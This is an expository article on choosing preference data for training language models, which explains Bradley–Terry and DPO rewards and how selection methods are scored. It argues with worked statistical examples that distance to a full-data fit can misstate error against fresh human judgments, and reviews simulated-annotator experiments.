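# Testing preference data selection against full-data fits and against fresh human judgments

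## Preference data, selection methods and what they are scored against

Preference data records which of two or more answers people preferred. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, to shift its output towards answers that people prefer. Human judgments cost money and training on them takes computing time, so researchers have proposed many ways to select the most useful comparisons. The usual claim is that a small, well-chosen share of the data trains a model as well as the full set, and sometimes better. How far to believe this depends on the test, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers may compare the result with a model trained on all the data, with human labels set aside from the same collection, with evaluations by another AI model, or with new judgments from people.

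### How pairs get their labels

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the one the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of judgments on the output of several models. Asked who the South African president is, an older model answered only "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Most people find it much easier to make such a choice than to write an ideal answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 to learn from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards.

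What a preference label means depends partly on how it was collected. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had 3,603 annotators in five countries rank responses by personal opinion, with no external rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had annotators compare long research reports without allowing ties. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. The guidelines suggested that each annotator spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair, so a thousand pairs would take at least 500 hours of work.

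Even careful preference labels are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses side by side on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated some of their judgments three days later and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first rated one response much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

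Many developers now use a model to label preference data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) generated several responses per prompt, used a judge model to score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. It kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. *TaP* (2025) offers some support for using a model as the labeller. On 300 randomly sampled prompts, human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and agreement between a human and a model reached 90.33%. Labelling would presumably be harder for the model if the data were selected for pairs close in quality instead of at random.

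### From labels to a trained model

Most of the methods in this field rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden number r(x, y), its reward. The probability that a person prefers response a to response b is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If a has reward 2 and b has reward 1, σ(2 − 1) is about 0.73, so a would win about 73 comparisons in 100. A difference of 3 raises that to about 95, and a difference of 0 lowers it to 50. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so we can estimate the difference between two rewards from comparisons, but not their absolute level.

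The formula also assumes that all annotators share one reward function. Liu and colleagues describe a common relaxation, which multiplies the reward difference by a reliability parameter for each annotator. With a parameter of 0.5, the 73% above falls to 62%. The parameter handles carelessness better than real disagreement about what makes a good answer.

A reward model is a network that estimates r(x, y). Developers usually build one by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a component that produces a single number. They then train it to maximize the probability of the observed labels under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, and much of the theory of selection assumes this simplified case. The trained reward model stands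 in for human judgment while reinforcement learning tunes the language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that it remains a proxy, and that the data leave it underdetermined outside the range they cover. The choice of pairs therefore limits which distinctions a reward model can learn.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It starts from the standard goal of maximising expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from a reference model (usually the language model as it stood before preference training). The best possible policy π for that goal, meaning the best rule for assigning probabilities to responses, has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

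r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The difference can be put into the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can train the language model on the labels as a classifier of pairs. Researchers call the first term the implicit reward. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of response a and halved that of b, the implicit reward margin between them is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. Anyone with both models can compute this margin for any pair without human input, and many selection methods use it.

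### Choosing what to train on and choosing what to label

The pool is the full set of pairs, labelled or not, from which a method may choose, and the label budget is the number of labelled pairs it may use. In subset selection the researcher picks which already labelled pairs to train on, while in active querying the researcher picks which unlabelled pairs to send to an annotator. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats both settings with the same mathematics, but presents subset selection as a way to save computing time and active querying as a way to save human labour.

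If a subset method matches full training with 10% of the pairs, somebody has still paid to label the other 90%. The method may also have used the labels to choose, for instance by discarding pairs whose label contradicts a reward model. A querying method can't do this because it chooses pairs before they are labeled, so results for subset methods don't carry over to querying methods.

Active querying can have many pairs to choose from, since sixteen responses to one prompt already give 120. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that developers commonly generate only a few responses per prompt and label one pair or all of them, although generating text is cheap and labelling is expensive. They propose generating many more responses and labelling only the most informative pairs.

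### Selection signals

One family of methods selects pairs about which the current model is uncertain. Under Bradley–Terry, the information a label carries is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and less than a fifth of that at p = 0.95. If people are evenly split on a pair, p will stay at 0.5 however much data is collected, so some methods instead measure how uncertain the model is about p. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) attaches an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model and queries the pair on which their predictions vary most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) favours near ties, where the confidence interval for the reward difference still includes zero, so it is not yet clear which response is better.

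Selecting by reward margin, the estimated difference in reward between the two responses, can lead to the opposite choice. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep the pairs with large margins. They argue that labelling errors most easily flip close pairs, and that such errors shrink the fitted parameters towards zero. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit margin to measure how difficult a pair is, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree over whether hard pairs help or hinder. Zhao and Jun are looking for the new label that would teach the model most, whereas Deng and colleagues are deciding which existing labels to trust, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Some rules combine uncertainty with margin. The active method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, first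 shortlists pairs by the model's uncertainty and then takes those with the largest implicit margins.

Diversity methods select data to cover the pool. The most developed version borrows from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements under a fixed budget. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the overall region of parameter values compatible with the data. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool in which all questions but one have the same features, and only that one is informative about a further feature. With 1,000 such questions, random selection would reach it about once in 1,000 queries, while an optimal design gives it a share of the budget that does not shrink as the pool grows. Han and colleagues object that most such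 designs are meant to estimate preferences or rewards accurately, and derive one meant to improve the quality of the final language model.

The remaining signal is agreement between reward sources. Deng and colleagues take the margin from an external reward model and the implicit margin from a small DPO-trained model, convert each margin into a probability that the label is correct, and combine the two as if they were independent evidence. Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99. If the second is 0.2 instead, the result is 0.69 and the pair ranks lower.

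### The sample-efficiency ratio and the random baseline

Researchers often report a sample-efficiency ratio, which is the number of labels a baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the number their method needs. If random choice takes 10,000 labels to reach 70% accuracy and a selection method takes 4,000, the ratio is 2.5.

The ratio can make a method look better than it is when learning curves are flat. Suppose random choice scores 70.0% with 10,000 labels and 70.5% with 20,000, and the method scores 70.5% with 10,000. The ratio is 2, but the gain at 10,000 labels is half a percentage point. The ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Asghari and colleagues report a more than tenfold gain over a procedure that collects all its labels before updating the language model, so the gain reflects the training procedure as well as the choice of pairs. They also ran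 an online version that queries two of sixteen responses at random, which is a much closer comparison.

The random baseline is the same training on randomly chosen pairs within the same budget. It separates the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of having that many labels. Preference pools contain a lot of repetition, so if a chosen tenth of the pool comes within a point of full training, a random tenth might too. The pool, rather than the selection method, would then explain the result. Kveton and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues both note that uniform random choice is competitive on real problems where the data already cover the feature space fairly evenly.

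### Four references for a result

The easiest reference to obtain is a full-data fit, a model trained on every labelled pair in the pool. It predicts a preference for any pair without further annotation. In one set of experiments, Kveton and colleagues treat the DPO solution on the whole dataset as the ground truth and measure how far the fit to each selected subset is from it. Any flaw in the pool, or in the kind of model fitted to it, then carries over into the ground truth.

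Held-out labels are human labels that researchers collect along with the training labels but set aside for testing. They come from the same annotators, or from others recruited the same way, working under the same instructions, so a quirk of the collection affects both training and test data. They also cover only the responses in the collection, not the new ones a language model writes after being trained on the preferences.

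Most researchers score new responses with a proxy judge, which is a reward model or language model used in place of people. Deng and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. A proxy judge can score thousands of answers quickly, but its scores reflect its own standard, which may differ from that of human readers.

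Fresh human judgments are labels that people give after selection and training, on items drawn independently of the selection. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compares AI answers with real posts from a discussion platform, shows roughly how to collect them. One hundred annotators saw two answers side by side in random order, without being told which came from the AI, and said which they would rather endorse. A test of data selection would instead compare answers from a model trained on the selected pairs with answers from a model trained on random or full data. Collecting such judgments is slow and expensive, and most selection studies do without them.

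A full-data fit can serve as a target or as a baseline. With a full-data target, a subset model is scored on how closely it matches the full-data model, so it can at best equal it. With a full-data baseline, both models are scored against something else, and the subset model can score higher. Suppose the full-data model agrees with people on 720 of 1,000 test pairs, and a subset model disagrees with it on 100 pairs but agrees with people on 60 of those. Scored against the full-data target, the subset model has a 10% error rate, because all 100 disagreements count as errors. Scored against people's judgments, it is right on 740 pairs to the full-data model's 720, because it is right on 60 of the 100 disagreements and the full-data model is right on the other 40.

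Papers often don't state whether full-data training is a target to match or a baseline to beat. *Data-DPO* (2026), which concerns example answers for instruction training rather than preference pairs, sets the goal as performance "close to, or even better than" full-data training. That wording fits both roles, so a reader has to look up the metric to know which is meant.

The choice of reference can also make a test circular. If the reference is not independent of what is being tested, some of their agreement is automatic. Some circularity is unavoidable with a full-data target, because the selected pairs are part of the data used to fit it. As the subset grows towards the whole pool, the model fitted to the subset must converge with the full-data model, even if the labels are poor. ADPO+, one of the two algorithms of Kveton and colleagues, adds to the circularity by using the pool's logged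 labels to decide which pairs to select. Proxy judges can also cause circularity. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, a single reward model, trained on human feedback, supplies the training labels and also scores the finished language models, so a language model scores higher if it has learned the reward model's errors about human preferences.

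## The statistics of using a full-data fit as the target

### What the distance to a full-data fit measures

Using a full-data fit as the target means scoring a subset model by its distance from the full-data model. Anyone who wants to use the subset model cares instead about its distance from what people prefer. The relation between these distances is easiest to see when the model is a single number, such as the percentage of people who prefer the longer of two answers. In this example, the human target is the true percentage, the full fit is the estimate from all the labels, and the subset fit is the estimate from some of them.

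An estimate can miss the human target through variance or through bias. The variance measures how much the estimate would change from one collection of labels to another. The bias is the average miss, which stays the same however many labels of that kind the researcher collects. Write V_N and b_N for the variance and bias of the full fit, and V_S and b_S for those of the subset fit. The expected squared error of the subset fit is then

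human error = V_S + b_S².

The distance to the full fit is harder to work out, because the two fits share labels and so tend to move together. Hausman (1976), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, found a simple answer for a full fit that is efficient, meaning that no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance. Such a fit must be uncorrelated with the difference between itself and any other unbiased estimate. Suppose instead that the full fit tended to be too high whenever the subset fit was higher still. We could then subtract a small multiple of the difference from the full fit. The result would still be unbiased, since the difference averages zero, but its variance would be lower, and the full fit would not have been efficient after all. The subset fit is the full fit plus the difference, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add up, so

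variance of (subset fit − full fit) = V_S − V_N.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a Bradley–Terry model, is efficient in large samples if the model is correct. The selection must also ignore the labels. The optimal designs of Mukherjee and colleagues meet this condition because the researcher can compute the whole plan before anyone answers a question.

Once we allow for bias, the score becomes

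expected squared distance = V_S − V_N + (b_S − b_N)².

This score leaves out two parts of the error against human judgments, because it subtracts the full fit's noise and ignores any bias the two fits share. If the annotators liked long answers more than other people do, both fits have the same bias and the last term is zero. When the subset is the full dataset, V_S equals V_N and b_S equals b_N, so the score is zero by construction.

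If the two biases are equal, the human error of any subset is its distance to the full fit plus the human error of the full fit, V_N + b_N². Since the added term is the same for every subset, the score ranks selection methods correctly but exaggerates the ratio between their errors.

### A worked example

Suppose the human target is 60%, and a pool of about 2,400 labels comes from annotators who favour long answers slightly more than most people do. The full fit centres on 62%, so its bias is 2 percentage points. With that many labels its variance is about 1, so its human error is about 1 + 2² = 5.

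A random quarter of the pool has the same bias and four times the variance. Its squared distance to the full fit is 4 − 1 = 3, and its human error is 4 + 4 = 8. Suppose a better design reaches a variance of 2 with the same 600 labels, perhaps by balancing the kinds of prompt so that the mix no longer varies by chance. Its squared distance is 2 − 1 = 1, and its human error is 2 + 4 = 6. Compared with random choice, the design reduces the squared distance to the full fit by two thirds but human error by only 25%.

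The sample-efficiency ratio, by contrast, is 2 whichever score we use. Random choice would need half the pool to bring its variance down to 2, and it would then match the design on both scores. The ratio is the same for both scores only because all the fits have the same bias.

The exaggeration grows as the subset approaches the whole pool. A fit to a random 90% of the labels has a variance of about 1.11, which puts it 0.11 from the full fit. Going from a quarter of the labels to 90% divides this distance by 27, while the error against fresh human judgments falls by a little over a third, from 8 to 5.11.

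Much larger discrepancies are possible with another common score, the ratio of the subset fit's loss on the whole pool to the full fit's loss. Raskutti and Mahoney (2014), in *A statistical perspective on randomized sketching for ordinary least-squares*, studied linear regressions with p coefficients, fitted to r sampled rows out of n. For several sampling schemes, the loss on all n rows is about 1 + p/r times that of the full fit, up to constants, while the error in predicting the true, noise-free values is about n/r times that of the full fit. With a million rows, 100 coefficients and a sample of 10,000, the loss is only about 1% higher, but the prediction error is about 100 times higher. Noise in the data makes up most of the loss and is the same for both fits, so even a large difference in prediction error barely changes the ratio of their losses.

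Selection can do much better than n/r when a small number of rows carry most of the information. Raskutti and Mahoney measure this with leverage scores, which are high for rows with unusual features. If k rows have high scores and the rest have low ones, sampling by leverage without reweighting reduces the factor to about k/r. With 20,000 such rows in the example above, the factor would be 2 instead of 100.

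*Asymptotics for Sketching in Least Squares Regression* (2018) avoids the problem by measuring the errors of both the reduced-data fit and the full-data fit against the true parameter, then dividing the first error by the second. In the scalar example, this ratio is 8/5 = 1.6 for the random quarter and 6/5 = 1.2 for the better design. Outside a simulation, calculating it requires an independent estimate of the true parameter.

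### A better subset can be further from the full fit

Suppose the researcher drops the annotators who answered fastest and draws 600 labels from the rest. This reduces the bias from 2 points to 1, while the variance is 4, as for the random quarter. Human error falls to 4 + 1 = 5, so a quarter of the labels now gives the same human error as the full fit. The squared distance to the full fit rises to (4 − 1) + (1 − 2)² = 4.

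| Fit | Bias | Variance | Squared distance to full fit | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Random quarter | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Better-designed quarter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Quarter with bad labels removed | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The cleaned quarter has the lowest human error of the three subsets but the largest distance from the full fit. If cleaning removed all the bias, human error would fall to 4, below that of the full fit, but the distance would rise to 7. The distance also doesn't distinguish a reduction in bias from an increase. A faulty cleaning that raised the bias to 3 would give the same distance as the successful one, 4, but a human error of 13.

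In a Hausman test, economists compare an estimate that is efficient if their model is correct with a noisier one that they expect to remain consistent even if the model has a particular fault. They treat a large gap between the two as evidence against the efficient estimate, whereas researchers who use a full-data target treat it as evidence against the noisier one, the subset fit.

Sueishi (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity*, proves that a Hausman test can reject because the noisier estimate is biased, even when the efficient one is not. The test also has no power to detect a bias that the two estimates share. Sueishi concludes that economists can use such a test to judge an estimate only if they add assumptions that they cannot check against the data. Selection studies have the same limitation, so we can't tell from the distance to the full-data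 fit alone whether a method has introduced a bias or removed one.

The example assumes that the difference between the two fits has variance V_S − V_N. Hausman's proof of this relation requires an unbiased full fit, and the full fit here is off by 2 points, so the proof doesn't apply. The relation can also hold under weaker conditions. *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter* (2020) allows the efficient estimate to converge to a wrong value, and derives the same relation if no weighted average of the two estimates has a lower variance than the efficient one. For plain averages of independent, equally noisy labels, the relation follows from arithmetic as long as the selection ignores the labels, because the labels that the fits share give them a covariance of exactly V_N.

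The relation isn't guaranteed to hold for a misspecified neural reward model, but the reversal doesn't require it to hold exactly. The stipulation amounts to a correlation of 0.5 between the cleaned fit and the full fit, and the cleaned quarter is further from the full fit than the random quarter is at any correlation below 0.75.

### Why a selected subset can settle on different parameters

Even without bad labels, the two fits can have different biases if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences. Training then finds a compromise that depends on the mix of pairs in the training data.

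Suppose half the pairs in a pool answer factual questions, where people choose the longer response 80% of the time, and half answer casual requests, where they choose it 40% of the time. The model has one parameter, the log-odds that the longer response wins, and ignores the kind of prompt. Trained on the whole pool, it estimates 60%, or log-odds of 0.41. Suppose a method then selects pairs in proportion to p(1 − p), the uncertainty of the outcome, which is 0.16 for factual questions and 0.24 for casual requests. Casual requests then make up 60% of the subset, and the estimate falls to 56%, or log-odds of 0.24. Collecting more labels by the same rule will make the estimate more precise, but it will stay around 56%. A rule that chose only casual requests would reverse the sign, and the model would favor shorter responses.

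A model with a separate parameter for each kind of prompt would recover 80% and 40% from any mixture, so the selection would affect only the precision of the estimates. Real reward models have far more parameters, but they still have to generalise from some prompts to others, and few people would call them correctly specified.

It also isn't obvious that 60% is the right compromise. If 60% of the requests from a product's users are casual, the subset fit, not the full fit, has the correct average for them. Liu and colleagues raise the related question of whether a reward model should estimate the average annotator's preferences, those of a subgroup, those of each individual, or some robust combination. A researcher who adopts the full-data target accepts the pool's weighting of prompts and annotators, which may reflect little more than which ones were easy to find.

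The standard correction is to weight each selected pair by the inverse of its probability of selection. Pairs that the method rarely picks then count for more, and the fit returns to 60% on average. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives such weights for querying items one at a time, and points out that without them training optimises the wrong objective. Almost all research on active learning uses the uncorrected average loss on the chosen points, which, according to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), is a biased estimate of both the loss over the full pool and the loss over the population.

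Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* found that the bias could help large networks trained on little data, because it acted as a form of regularisation. One reason, described in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021), is that overfitting makes the training loss too low, whereas selecting difficult examples makes it too high. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one may not improve the model.

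Whether to use weights can depend on the target even when the model is correct and the labels are unbiased. Ma, Mahoney and Yu (2013), in *A Statistical Perspective on Algorithmic Leveraging*, simulated linear regressions with 1,000 rows, sampled rows in proportion to their leverage, and fitted the sample with and without inverse weights. When leverage was very uneven, the unweighted fit often had the lowest bias and variance relative to the true coefficients, though the advantage was modest. It could be badly biased relative to the full fit, because over repeated samples from one dataset the unweighted fits centre on a version of the full fit that gives high-leverage rows more influence. Both this version and the ordinary full fit are unbiased for the true coefficients, but they differ on any given dataset. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest the unweighted fit for estimating the true coefficients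 and a weighted method for approximating the full fit.

A selected subset can also end up closer to the truth than the full fit. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, trained logistic regressions to classify images from a pool of 34,345. They chose the training images without looking at their labels, using the predictions of a surrogate model trained on a separate set. Good selection kept test error close to the full-data level with as little as 40% of the pool, and sometimes reduced it below that level. A surrogate trained on 1,472 images worked about as well as one trained on 14,720.

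For models with few parameters, Kolossov and colleagues explain how a subset can beat the full data by looking at the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Greater curvature makes the parameters easier to estimate. Selection with inverse weights leaves the curvature of the expected loss unchanged, while selection without them can increase it. They also show that there is no limit to how much less accurate unbiased weighting can be than biased schemes. In Hausman's setting, no subset could beat the full fit, because the full fit is assumed to be efficient. If a subset does beat it in a large sample, an assumption has failed, and using the full-data fit as the target would penalise the improvement.

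### Choosing pairs by their labels

The selection rules in the last examples change the mix of pairs but not the outcomes within each kind of pair. A rule that uses the labels can also distort those outcomes, and then even a correctly specified model can give biased estimates.

*Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (Wang, Zhu and Ma, 2017) derives the sampling probabilities that bring a subset fit closest to the full fit. The result applies to the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards because that model is a logistic regression. An item's sampling probability is proportional to |y − p|, the gap between its label (1 or 0) and the full fit's predicted probability, times a term that depends on its features. Items whose labels have low probability under the full fit are therefore more likely to be selected.

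Suppose that in 1,000 pairs with the same features, people preferred the first response 80% of the time. The 800 labels for the first response each have a gap of 0.2, and the 200 against it each have a gap of 0.8. The gaps in each group add up to 160, so selecting pairs in proportion to their gaps will produce a subset with about equally many of each label. A model trained on that subset without weights would give each response about a 50% chance of being preferred. The same would happen if the true figure were 60% or 95%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing each item's contribution by its selection probability, which restores the 800 to 200 ratio. Standard DPO training gives all pairs the same weight, so using the selection rule without adding the weights would erase the preferences the model was supposed to learn.

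Discarding labels that contradict a reward model has the opposite effect. If a filter removes half of the 200 dissenting labels, 800 of the remaining 900 favour the first response, and the estimate rises from 80% to 89%. The rise corrects the estimate if the discarded labels were mistakes, but introduces a new bias if they came from people with different tastes. The subset fit moves the same distance from the full fit in both cases.

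Active querying also causes bias when it uses earlier labels to choose the next pair. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) simulated a method of marking exams in which judges compare two pieces of work at a time. Each of the 100 items had 20 comparisons. Pairs were either random or followed the rules of a Swiss chess tournament, which match items with similar numbers of wins so far. Hamilton and Tawn fitted Bradley–Terry models with four penalties, which pull extreme estimates towards the middle. All four greatly reduced the bias under random pairing, but only one worked under the Swiss system.

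The usual formulas treat the list of which items were compared as fixed. This is harmless when pairs are chosen at random, but in a Swiss tournament each round depends on earlier results, so the list carries information about the quality of the items. Hamilton and Tawn removed most of the resulting bias with a resampling correction, but their results suggest that V_S − V_N is unreliable for any method that updates its choices as labels come in. The same bias inflates the usual measures of an assessment's reliability.

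### Circularity through shared labels

For a plain average we can work out how much of the agreement between the two fits comes from the labels they share. If the subset contains a fraction f of the labels, the full fit is f times the subset average plus (1 − f) times the average of the remaining labels. It follows that

subset fit − full fit = (1 − f) × (subset fit − average of the remaining labels).

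The score reflects three quarters of the gap between the selected and unselected labels when the selected subset is a quarter of the pool, but only a tenth when it is 90% of the pool. Suppose the selected quarter contains careless labels that raise its average by 4 points. They also raise the full fit by 1 point, so the distance between the fits grows by only 3.

Comparing the subset fit with a fit to the unselected pairs would remove this overlap. In the worked example, the random quarter would have an expected squared distance of 4 + 4/3, or about 5.3, instead of 3. But the unselected labels come from the same annotators, so a shared taste for long answers would still cancel out of the comparison. The unselected pairs may also be unrepresentative because they are the ones the selection method left out.

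The circularity is worse if a method can use the labels to choose a subset that matches the full fit. A pool of 2,400 labels contains an enormous number of 600-label subsets whose average almost exactly equals the average of the whole. A method that found one would have a distance near zero and a human error of 5, the same as the full fit's. This is useful compression for someone who already has the labels, but it isn't evidence about active querying, where the labels don't exist yet.

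### The case for the full-data target

For some purposes the full-data fit is the right target. Wang and colleagues had in mind datasets such as census records and the output of particle colliders, where the labels exist, the analyst has settled on a logistic regression, and the only obstacle is computing time. With n records and d variables, each step of the usual fitting procedure takes time proportional to nd², and the procedure needs many steps. Their two-step method fits a small pilot sample, uses it to approximate the best sampling probabilities, and then fits the selected records, in time proportional to nd. Whether the full fit is biased doesn't matter here, because the analyst would have used it anyway if it had taken less time to compute. Kolossov and colleagues note that sampling by leverage began in numerical linear algebra with the same aim. A developer who plans to train on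 a whole preference dataset and wants the same model with less computing is in a similar position.

A closer approximation to the full-data fit is not always worth having. Wang and colleagues remark that one could keep sampling, with repeats, until the sample was larger than the original dataset. The estimate would get ever closer to the full-data fit but no closer to the true parameters, since the full-data fit has an error of order 1/√n.

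A full-data fit also has practical advantages as a target in studies that are ultimately about human preferences. Suppose two models agree with people on about 72% of pairs. A test with 1,000 human labels estimates each figure with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so it can easily miss a real difference of one point. A full-data fit can score any number of pairs, which removes most of this sampling error. The researcher can also repeat the selection hundreds of times with different random seeds, and another group can rerun the experiment against the same reference.

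These advantages matter most when the methods being compared share the full fit's bias. That is plausible if they train the same kind of model and either choose pairs at random or choose them without regard to the labels and correct with weights. The difference between two methods' squared distances from the full fit then equals the difference in their human error. In the worked example, the squared distances are 3 and 1 and the human errors are 8 and 6, so both differences are 2. Researchers would therefore be safer reporting differences, or sample-efficiency ratios, than saying that a method has cut the error to a third.

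A bootstrap can also estimate the variance that the score leaves out. It draws a sample as large as the pool, with replacement, refits the model and measures how far the fit moves. The average squared movement over many repetitions estimates V_N. Adding V_N = 1 to the distances of 3 for the random quarter and 1 for the better design recovers their variances of 4 and 2. The squared bias, 4 in both cases, accounts for half of the random quarter's human error and two thirds of the better design's. Resampling from the pool cannot reveal this bias, because every sample comes from the same annotators.

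## Experiments with annotators simulated from a fitted model

Many experiments on active querying use no human annotators. The researchers fit a model to an existing preference dataset, use it to answer the selection method's queries, and score the method on how well it recovers the fitted model's preferences. The simulated labels are new random draws, so the learner and its target have no labels in common, unlike a subset fit and a full-data fit. The score therefore includes all of the learner's variance, but it doesn't measure how much the fitted model's preferences differ from people's.

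### An optimal design for ranking answers

Mukherjee and colleagues studied how to choose questions for annotators, who rank several answers to each. They assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of d features, with unknown weights θ*, and that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. An annotator picks each answer as the best with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks from the remaining answers in the same way until none are left. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-reward answer comes first about 67% of the time, and the full ranking is correct about 49% of the time.

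The plan consists of shares π(i), the fraction of the query budget that goes to question i. A matrix A_i holds the feature differences between every two answers to that question. The design chooses the shares that maximise

log det V, where V = Σ π(i) A_i A_iᵀ.

Suppose there are two features and each question is informative about only one of them. If a share s of the budget goes to questions about the first feature, the determinant is proportional to s(1 − s). It is largest at s = 0.5 and falls to zero if either feature gets nothing, so the design must include questions about both features, even if few in the pool bear on one of them. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the shares that maximise the determinant also minimise the largest uncertainty about any question in the pool. They also prove that some optimal plan needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, however many the pool contains.

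The experiments tested the design on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked AI answers, with five answers each, and 2,000 from a dataset published by Anthropic, with two answers each. A language model turned each question and each answer into 768 numbers, which a random projection reduced to 10 for Nectar and 6 for Anthropic's data. Multiplying every question number by every answer number gave 100 features for Nectar and 36 for Anthropic's data. With 36 features, at least one optimal plan uses no more than 666 of the 2,000 questions.

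Mukherjee and colleagues next fitted θ* to the dataset's own rankings by maximum likelihood and did not use those rankings again. Whenever a method queried a question, they drew a ranking from the Plackett–Luce model with weights θ*. After n queries, the method estimated the weights from the simulated rankings, again by maximum likelihood, and used them to sort the answers to all 2,000 questions. Its ranking loss was the average number of answer pairs per question that it ordered differently from θ*. They averaged this loss over 100 runs.

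On Anthropic's data, the optimal design needed 300 queries to reach the lowest loss that its closest competitors, including random choice, reached with 1,000. On Nectar, it needed 150 queries to match what its closest competitor reached with 500. That competitor was APO, a selection method from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). In both cases, the competitors needed about 3.3 times as many queries. This ratio may overstate the design's advantage, because it is measured at the end of the competitors' learning curves, which is usually the flattest part.

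The Nectar ratio may also compare queries of unequal size. APO works with pairs, so Mukherjee and colleagues split each list of five answers into ten pairs before applying it. If each APO query was then one comparison, its 500 queries produced 500 comparisons, while 150 rankings of five answers imply 1,500. On Anthropic's data every query is a single pair, so the ratio of 300 queries to 1,000 is easier to interpret.

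GPT-4 produced Nectar's original rankings, and some of the answers it ranked were its own. Kveton and colleagues' Nectar experiment is therefore two steps away from human judgment, because the simulated annotator approximates GPT-4's rankings, which approximate people's. The experiment on Anthropic's dataset is only one step away, because its simulated annotator approximates labels that came from people.

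### A large reward model in place of raters

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used a simulated annotator much larger than the model that learned from its labels. The annotator was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a Google language model, and trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On held-out human labels, it predicted the preferred response 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. For each query, it scored both responses, and the program sampled a label using the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula.

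Two labels drawn for the same query agreed about 62% of the time on average. This is the agreement expected when 74.5% of raters favour one response, since 0.745² + 0.255² is about 0.62. Even with the simulator's exact rewards, a learner could therefore predict at most about 75% of its labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute most of this noise to differences among raters, because they think one person is unlikely to answer the same query inconsistently. But the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their preferences after three days, so people seem less consistent than Dwaracherla and colleagues assume.

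The learner generated 100 responses to each prompt with the smaller Gemini Nano and chose two of them to compare. Passive exploration, the baseline, took two random responses from the language model. Infomax used an ensemble of ten small networks and chose the pair on which their predicted preferences varied most. Double Thompson sampling drew one network at random and took the response it scored highest, then kept drawing networks until one scored a different response highest, so that both responses in the pair had some chance of being the best.

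To test a learner, Dwaracherla and colleagues had it pick the best of 100 Gemini Nano responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The learner's win rate was the average probability that the simulator would prefer the chosen response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept using queries to learn about responses that already seemed poor.

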